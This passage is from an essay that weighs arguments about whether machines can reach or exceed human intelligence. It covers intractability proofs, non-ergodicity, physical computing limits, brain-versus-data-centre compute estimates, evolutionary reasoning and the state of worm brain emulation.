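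A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter. For example, there is no known fast way to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a logical formula, but fast methods exist when the formula is a list of conditions with two variables each. Showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases would require studying it, and the proof names human behaviour but includes no information about it. The authors themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

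Learning methods succeed by favouring some patterns over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. The network that sorted ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which helps because a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right. The same design would be useless on scrambled pixels. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved engineers can't find a bias that suits the whole of human behaviour, and that a proof would first need a mathematical description of what people do.

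The authors' nearest thing to an answer is that the proof allows only distributions from which a fast program could generate examples. According to Guerzhoy, both their paper and a social media post by van Rooij treat this restriction as significant. But a fast program can also generate encrypted text, or strings no person would ever write, so the restriction excludes very little. A better defence might begin with the authors' remark that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. If so, the record of human behaviour could contain unlearnable parts, such as messages that someone encrypted by hand. Guerzhoy considers this too. Learning becomes easier if the data include the working on paper. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, the learner has to guess coded messages, which other people can't do either.

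Ingenia's goal also differs from superhuman AI because her program has to resemble people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would fail her test if its best moves were ones no person would play. Even a valid proof that machines can't imitate us would leave open whether they could outperform us by learning from results.

### The repeated gamble

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in the 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates it in a form that depends on averages. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour follows explicit equations, from complex systems such as the brain, which exchange energy with their surroundings, evolve, and behave differently in different contexts. A computer can only run algorithms, and on their view an algorithm can only implement a mathematical model,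 so without an adequate model of the brain the computer has nothing to run.

They argue formally that no adequate model is available because complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One die thrown a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice thrown once. Suppose instead that each player tosses a coin before the game, then scores 6 in every round if it lands heads and 1 in every round if it lands tails. The average over many players is still about 3.5, but each player's own average is either 6 or 1. Formally, an ergodic system cannot be divided into separate regions that its path never leaves, and here the sixes and the ones are two such regions.

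Landgrebe and Smith take a subtler example from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Starting from $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, yet three of the four are losses. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds a player's wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the average over all possible results is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

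Training a machine learning model lowers its average error on a set of examples. A low training error is a reason to expect a low error later only if the later situations come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike those on record. Even excellent training results therefore don't guarantee good performance later. They write in their book that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

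Their own example counts against this. Wealth in the gamble is not ergodic, but the rule that produces it can be written in one line. A learner that watched a single player for 100 rounds would know both multipliers exactly and would usually estimate the odds to within ten percentage points. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple and reply that real complex systems lack such regularity. But a non-ergodic process can still be highly regular, so they would have to show separately that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns to learn from.

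Having no guarantee of success also doesn't mean that failure is certain. A child who learned addition from numbers below 1,000 can add larger ones, because the rule stays the same when the examples change. Theory alone can't show how often a trained model learns such rules.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, finds a similar shift between two meanings in the book's claim that we cannot model complex systems. The claim may mean that no one knows how to model them, or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and compare it with the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but most of their evidence concerns methods people have tried. When they deny that new mathematics could help, they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman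 and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

He also asks why the model has to be so good. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

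### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

Defenders of AI have two replies to doubts that a suitable program exists. One is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. With enough units, a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

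Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show how to find the network by training, that it covers only a fixed function over a bounded range, and that human behaviour may not be a stable function at all. The point about training is correct, and it shifts the dispute from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) found that surprisingly many sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, are also about what networks can learn, including several that seemed to make a stronger claim.

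The other reply comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This claim, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is much stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only what a clerk could work out by rote. Deutsch showed that Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so his universal machine is a quantum computer.

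The case for AI based on the principle is short. The brain is a finite physical system. It changes according to physical laws, which for an isolated quantum system take the form

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H describes the energies of the system's parts and how they interact, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the present state into the state after a time t. A universal quantum computer could therefore simulate the brain to any desired accuracy, and nothing in principle would stop a machine from doing what a brain does.

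Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics supplies only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or highly idealised settings. This objection is fair, and it means that the principle can't prove that AI is possible, but it doesn't show that AI is impossible.

Next, they object that a simulation would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, and that no one could measure all this. They say they are not claiming that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. That is a large concession, because it gives up any logical barrier of the kind Penrose wanted and leaves only an obstacle to copying one brain particle by particle. But people keep their abilities while the particles in their brains move about and are replaced, so a much coarser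 description might be enough.

Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. But every living person also follows a single path and cannot predict an open environment. Someone walking through an unfamiliar city can find the station without a predictive model of the city. An exact simulation with eyes, ears and some means of acting would respond as the person would. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation, so the simulation would be intelligent by their definition.

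### The parity test

Rapaport's shortest objection to the book is that people manage to hold conversations, so it is hard to see why an AI could not. This suggests a way to test any argument that machines cannot acquire intelligence, by replacing the machine with a child or with evolution. If the argument still works, it implies that human intelligence could not have arisen, so one of its premises must be false. Its defenders have to name a difference between the two cases and show that it matters.

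Children solve a problem like Ingenia's when they learn, from a few years of examples, to behave like the people around them. If no fast method can learn from every possible source, then children must start with strong expectations that suit human behaviour, many of them inherited through evolution. These expectations, or inductive biases, distinguish a child from Ingenia's imagined learner. Engineers can also supply inductive biases, and the theorem does not show that theirs can't be good enough.

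Van Rooij and her colleagues could say that evolution had an easier task. Ingenia has to match an existing pattern of behaviour, whereas evolution had no pattern to match, and anything it produced would have counted as success. That difference is real, but machines that learn by trial and error to win games or prove theorems don't have to match anyone's behaviour either. Nor does the difference set children apart from Ingenia, because they have to match the language of the people who raise them.

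Guerzhoy states the same test in terms of complexity theory. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one we observe only because there are no observers where it didn't happen. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the unlikely event, but it is easier still to doubt that the problem was intractable.

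Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain copes with non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But natural selection and childhood experience have prepared it a great deal, and both drew on samples of the past. If such samples could never equip a system for a changing world, they couldn't have equipped the brain. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't say that something outside physics supplied what those samples lacked.

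Landgrebe and Smith argue that a brain is itself a complex system and simply behaves as it does, whereas a computer needs a model. They also argue that practical skill, which is unconscious, guides most of what people do, and that no one could ever collect training data for it. These claims don't explain why the difference between brains and computers should limit what a computer can do. Evolution produced the brain without using equations that describe it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a brain's dynamics could be computed if someone knew them, so they would need to show that no search, however long, could find a program with similar abilities.

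The test shows only that some physical process reached human intelligence with finite resources, which may have been far greater than any company or government could supply. It also gives no reason to think that anything can go much beyond the human level. Either argument could still hold as a claim about the resources required, but it would then have to include an estimate of them.

### Predictions and results up to late 2026

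If van Rooij and colleagues are right, trained systems should remain very unlike people, and their performance should break down as situations become more complex. Experiments they cite give some support to the first prediction, since neural networks matched human speech recognition in some respects and failed badly in others. But the researchers also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, and by that rule no human-like AI could count as evidence against their claim.

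Their claim about performance has held up less well. They list reasoning and problem-solving among the capacities that no one can model even approximately. Two years later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. If the model's reasoning is nothing like a mathematician's, the theorem may still be right about resemblance, but disproving the conjecture didn't require that resemblance.

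Landgrebe and Smith have a general reason for dismissing good test results: Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Test questions leak into training data, and companies tune their models to the tests. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best score. Models that grade other models tend to favour longer answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after an audit found leaked solutions and faulty questions.

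These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A leaked solution makes a model look better than it is, while a test that rejects correct answers makes it look worse. OpenAI's auditors found some tests that rejected correct answers when they examined problems that a strong model kept failing. Landgrebe and Smith say that bad tests weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but are not an argument that it is impossible.

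They are less careful when they predict what good tests will show. They write that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are words or parts of words. Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it. If a writer has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of 20 words, and a training set of 100 trillion words contains at most one in a million of them. Almost every long request that a chatbot receives is therefore absent from its training material. Their own evidence also contradicts the prediction. They report that when SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with private code, was released, leading models solved about 23 per cent of its tasks. That is far below the scores on the older test, but a system that could not cope with unfamiliar material would have scored close to zero.

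Unsolved mathematical problems are even better tests, because there is no known answer that could have leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, so their theory never excluded success there. That reply is consistent, but it limits their prediction to open-ended work in a changing world, rather than new sequences of words in general.

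The book did make a prediction of that kind. It called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately throughout any conversation. It gave two examples of how such a network would fail: it would answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and it would not understand puns. Anyone can check that a chatbot of 2026 usually, though not always, does well at both. A long conversation that depends on something said months earlier is a harder test than a pun.

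Programming falls between mathematics and conversation, since programming languages have fixed rules but the software has to work in a company that keeps changing. In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can go wrong when companies use AI-written code. They also describe language models there as "very effective and efficient" for software engineering, provided someone carefully reviews the output.

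## Physical limits, evolution and the room above the human level

Human brains exist, so physics allows intelligence at the human level, but it might still rule out anything much better. If a general limit on intelligence lay close to the level people have already reached, neither a better training method nor a perfect copy of a brain could lead to superhuman AI.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

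Computation has a minimum energy cost, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and a computer resets it to 0. The cell could have been in two states and can now be in only one, so its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, has fallen. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer must raise the entropy of its surroundings by giving off heat. The least energy it can give off for each erased bit is

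E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this Landauer bound is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the brain runs on about 20 watts and is orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calculated that 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases several bits per operation, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do roughly 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, or 10¹⁹ with multiplication circuits like today's. A computer that keeps enough information to run every step backwards erases nothing, so in principle it could do very long calculations with very little energy.

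Today's computers use about a billion times the minimum energy set by the Landauer bound, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). At current rates of improvement, they would reach that bound by the end of the century. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) suggests that progress could meet a limit sooner, because the energy needed to erase a bit may rise with the speed of erasure. If this happens in real memory chips, standard silicon technology will reach a physical limit within about two decades. That would end progress in one kind of chip, but it would be a barrier to superhuman AI only if such AI needed far more computing than those chips could supply.

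*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain much closer to the limit. In its model, the brain does up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second. If each operation erases 128 bits, this would take at least 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts on computing and communication, or 1.26 times that minimum. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of operations. If the brain does 10¹⁵ a second, Carlsmith's best guess, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts, and the brain uses about 8,000 times as much. Even if the brain were at the limit, machines could do more computation than it does, because the limit applies to each erased bit and a machine can draw more than the brain's 20 watts.

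### The brain and a 2026 data centre

Carlsmith mainly counted the signals that pass between neurons and estimated the arithmetic needed to reproduce their effect. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

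Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. The range could be too low if the branches of a neuron do complicated calculations of their own, or too high if large groups of neurons work as one unit to overcome noise. He illustrated the second possibility with Nvidia's V100 computer chip. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might count one operation for every transistor at every tick of its clock and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but it actually does about 10¹⁴.

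These estimates allow a rough comparison with the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's database *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and building permits, listed Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in November 2026. Epoch AI had projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the site would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips that year. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (*Deterministic Retrieval at Scale*, 2026), so Colossus 2 would reach about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

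| Operations a second needed to match one brain | Brains matched by Colossus 2 | Power per brain matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | 680 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | 68 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 | 680 megawatts |

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one site can do as much raw computation as 1.4 million brains, but it uses about 34 times as much power as a real brain does for the same amount of computation.

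The speeds in this comparison are peak speeds, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI notes that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to power use. A machine also needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. The comparison's biggest omission is software. Carlsmith assumed that the right program already existed, and finding one by training takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier, for example, took about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and 10¹⁹ to train. Nobody has a program that would make Colossus 2 the equal of a million skilled people, and a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason.

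The energy supply also leaves plenty of room for more computing. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that AI hardware does about 10¹² operations per joule in practice. If people devoted their entire present energy supply, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, to computing, they would get 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second, or some 14,000 times the peak of Colossus 2. This is an upper limit at today's efficiency, because people also need energy for food and heating, but it makes energy an unlikely cause of a ceiling near the human level.

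### Limits that apply only to brains

Natural selection stops favouring greater intelligence once its drawbacks for survival and reproduction outweigh its benefits, which may happen far below any physical limit. The mother's pelvis limits the size of a baby's head, and the adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy while making up about a fiftieth of its weight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that more intelligent animals may take longer to mature, and that animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning.

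Nerve signals are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second and the thinnest at around 1 metre a second, whereas signals in copper cable or optical fibre travel at roughly 200 million metres a second. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain, and light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time.

Slow signals make it hard to improve a brain by enlarging it. A brain doubled in length, width and height would have eight times the volume. Its long fibres would be twice as long, so they would have to carry signals twice as fast to keep delays the same. In insulated fibres, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so each fibre would also have to be twice as thick. It would then take up eight times the volume, leaving no room for extra long-distance connections.

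In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that trade-offs also limit mental abilities. A stimulant can improve attention in a distracted person but worsen it in someone who already concentrates well, because too narrow a focus makes people miss other things that matter. Improving one ability can also harm another part of life. A person who could not forget anything, for instance, would keep reliving painful events.

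None of the bodily limits applies to a data centre, which can keep growing after it is built and draw as much power as 47 million brains. The trade-offs are harder to dismiss, since any system with finite computing power has to divide it between the current task and everything else. But engineers can use one copy of a program for the task and another to monitor for surprises, while a person has to do both with one brain. Machines also have limits, such as how fast they can remove heat and move data, but there is no reason why these should stop progress where human biology did.

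### Why a ceiling at the human level would be a coincidence

Humans are the first species on Earth able to ask how intelligent anything could be, but that doesn't make them the most intelligent species possible. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and have had writing for about 5,000 years, so they began to develop science and computers very soon, in evolutionary terms, after becoming capable of it. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. If he is right, a general ceiling at the human level would mean that the minimum intelligence needed to build a computer happens to be about the most that physics allows.

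It is also unclear which human the ceiling would match. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that human intelligence is a spread of abilities rather than a single point. He was arguing against the idea that AI will suddenly begin runaway improvement once it passes the human level, but the observation is equally a problem for the view that AI must stop there. The ceiling would have to match the level of the best mathematician in mathematics, the best negotiator in negotiation, and so on through nearly all cognitive work.

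The argument is weaker when something ties the ceiling to people, for example when a model learns only from human writing. It also applies only to a ceiling at or very near the human level. A limit some distance above that level would not be a coincidence, and Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks such a limit is quite possible. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, but no more reason to think it is far below. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would predict from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on primate brain sizes, that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

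Walsh is right that the coincidence argument doesn't put the ceiling far above us. Particular skills provide better evidence of where it is. People studied chess for centuries, but the best programs now play so well that no grandmaster has a realistic chance against them. In the board game Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016, and a later version beat that program by 100 games to none. In both games, the best human play was well below what was possible. Other tasks have ceilings that people can reach. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will do better. It is unsettled how much of the work that matters leaves room above the best human performance, as chess does, particularly in fields where success is hard to measure. Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of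 2016, and thought the limits of electronic machines were likely to be much higher than those of the brain.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that vary separately, not a ladder with superhuman AI on a rung above people. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it more intelligent than a person. Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many of these abilities but thinks no single system will surpass them in all. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

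Superhuman AI doesn't require intelligence to have a single scale, and Kelly may be right that it doesn't have one. People can compare a system with the best humans at one kind of work at a time. Kelly compares AI with physical machines, none of which beats an average person at everything a body can do. A crane can't also be a racing car, because the same steel can't have both shapes. But a computer can store a thousand specialised programs and run whichever one a task requires, so to its user they would amount to one system that does everything.

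Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. He reasons that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite, so intelligence must be too. But the limit may still be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times the speed of the best human sprinter. His suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his main claim that intelligence is a mixture of separate abilities, because people would then have to be at the maximum of nearly all of them.

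### Experiments and the speed of discovery

Kelly's argument about science is more persuasive. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider. Similarly, no one can find out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years.

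Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this into a simple model. A researcher chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a productive test is therefore

β + (1 − β)r.

Greater intelligence means a higher β, but each test takes the same time whoever chooses it. Suppose β is 0.9 for an AI and 0.1 for a person, and one hypothesis in a hundred is productive. The AI's tests succeed 90.1 per cent of the time and the person's 10.9 per cent, so the AI makes discoveries about 8.3 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

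The figure of 9 comes from the values chosen for β, and nobody knows the right values for a human scientist. The model also assumes that a cleverer researcher cannot devise quicker tests, run more of them at once or think of hypotheses outside the pool, all of which good scientists do. Even so, the general point seems right. When each experiment takes a year and depends on the result of the one before, intelligence can reduce the number of experiments but cannot shorten them. This limits how fast knowledge can grow, not how intelligent a machine can be. A system that made discoveries eight times as fast as the best scientists would already be superhuman at science. It could do still better in mathematics and programming, where most tests run on a computer.

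### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution, a process without understanding, produced human intelligence. Chalmers argues that people can therefore probably produce intelligence at that level too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Like the parity test, the argument applies only to human-level intelligence.

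Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions. In one, engineers rerun evolution on computers. By their deliberately high estimate, the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then require 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³, or 10³⁷, operations a second. Different neuron models give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, and even the lowest figure is 500,000 times what Sharma's hardware could do with the world's whole energy supply. Engineers could avoid much of this computation by leaving out parts of natural evolution such as immune systems and lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

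The other version makes no assumption about method. If a blind process could find a design for human intelligence, the search cannot be extremely hard, and engineers should manage it too. Shulman and Bostrom object that even if intelligence arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not show that the search was easy.

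How serious this is depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. In one thought experiment, someone tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. A rival view adds the self-indication assumption, that your existence is itself evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

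Under the self-indication assumption, the objection almost disappears. Easy evolution would produce vastly more observers, so the fact that we exist strongly favours it. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that we live in one, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to rely on other evidence.

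### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. The step from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore cannot have needed extraordinary luck each time.

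Shulman lists three remaining explanations. The first is that human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The second is that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard. The third is that the luck may have come earlier, if the wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually good kind of nervous system that all its descendants inherited. The lack of a second species at the human level is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction.

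The timing of human evolution also narrows the possibilities. Suppose intelligence depends on n hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the life of a planet. The chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. For 7 steps this is about 22 per cent, which is unremarkable. For 100 steps it is about one in three billion, so there were probably only a few hard steps. On planets that complete them, the steps also tend to be spread out over the available time, so probably no more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

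One very hard evolutionary step is still enough to make human intelligence extremely rare. But that rarity would show only that the design was hard for evolution to find. Engineers don't have to begin where evolution did, because they can study about eight billion working human brains, and some engineers are trying to copy one.

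## Attempts to run a brain on a computer

No one has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. But researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several small nervous systems and turned some of those maps into computer models. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

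They call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A model that matches the behaviour in some other way is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

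### From tissue to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal, because a dead brain shows how neurons are connected but not when they fire. They use implanted electrodes, or a microscope after giving the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when they are active. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically and stain it with heavy metals. Finally, they cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.

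Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. This work takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the project lead of the 2025 report.

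Modellers next assign properties to the cells and synapses. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet, but reveals little about the molecules that determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and how strongly. Modellers must measure, infer or guess these properties. They then write equations for each neuron, link the equations according to the connectome and run the model on a computer.

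To produce behaviour, the model also needs a robotic or virtual body that sends it sensory signals and carries out its commands. Finally, researchers compare the model's neural activity and behaviour with the living animal's, preferably in situations they didn't use to build the model.

### How much detail is enough

In 2008 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which listed eleven levels of detail for a brain model.

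| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, without any neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Single neurons, their electrical pulses ("spikes") and their synapses |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
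| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | The ways proteins join into larger complexes |
| 9 | The position of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. That opinion assumes that there is a level below which detail no longer matters to behaviour, which Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. Programs that run old video games on new computers rely on this kind of separation. They reproduce the original chip's instructions but not the voltages in its transistors, because the chip treats any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1.

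Engineers designed chips to work that way, but nobody designed the brain, so it may not have such a clean separation. Brains do keep working while their particles move and are replaced, which is a good reason to expect a separation somewhere, but not necessarily at level 4. It would be much lower if, as some have proposed, neurons use quantum effects or compute with structures inside the cell.

The practical way to find out how much detail a brain model needs is to keep adding detail until its predictions stop improving. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, because their nervous systems are small enough for researchers to collect nearly every kind of data.

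### The worm's wiring and its signals

In 1986, researchers published the connectome, or map of neural connections, of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Mapping its 302 neurons cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in all. If wiring alone determined how signals travel, researchers should be able to use this map to predict which neurons respond when one becomes active.

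Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They altered the worms' genes so that purple light would activate a neuron and active neurons would glow. They held each worm still, aimed the light at a single neuron for up to half a second, and watched the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds before moving on to the next neuron. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

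The team compared the responses with the predictions of a model based on the connectome. The model set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, used gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and followed signals along every path through the network. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but the model predicted the size of each response less accurately than assigning every pair the same average value. The team then adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the measurements as well as possible, and the agreement was still poor.

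One reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules called neuropeptides. These drift through the surrounding fluid and can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet in normal worms it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not react. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only through neuropeptides.

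Some of the disagreement may have other causes. The model's assumptions about timing and other properties could be wrong, and the genetic changes slowed the worms' crawling to about a seventh of the normal speed. The experiment still shows that the worm's connectome is not enough to predict its signals, but it does not show that the worm is impossible to emulate. Predictions based on the measured responses matched the spontaneous activity of other worms better than predictions based on the wiring did. Existing instruments can therefore measure at least some of the missing information, and a model could include neuropeptides as a second network of connections.

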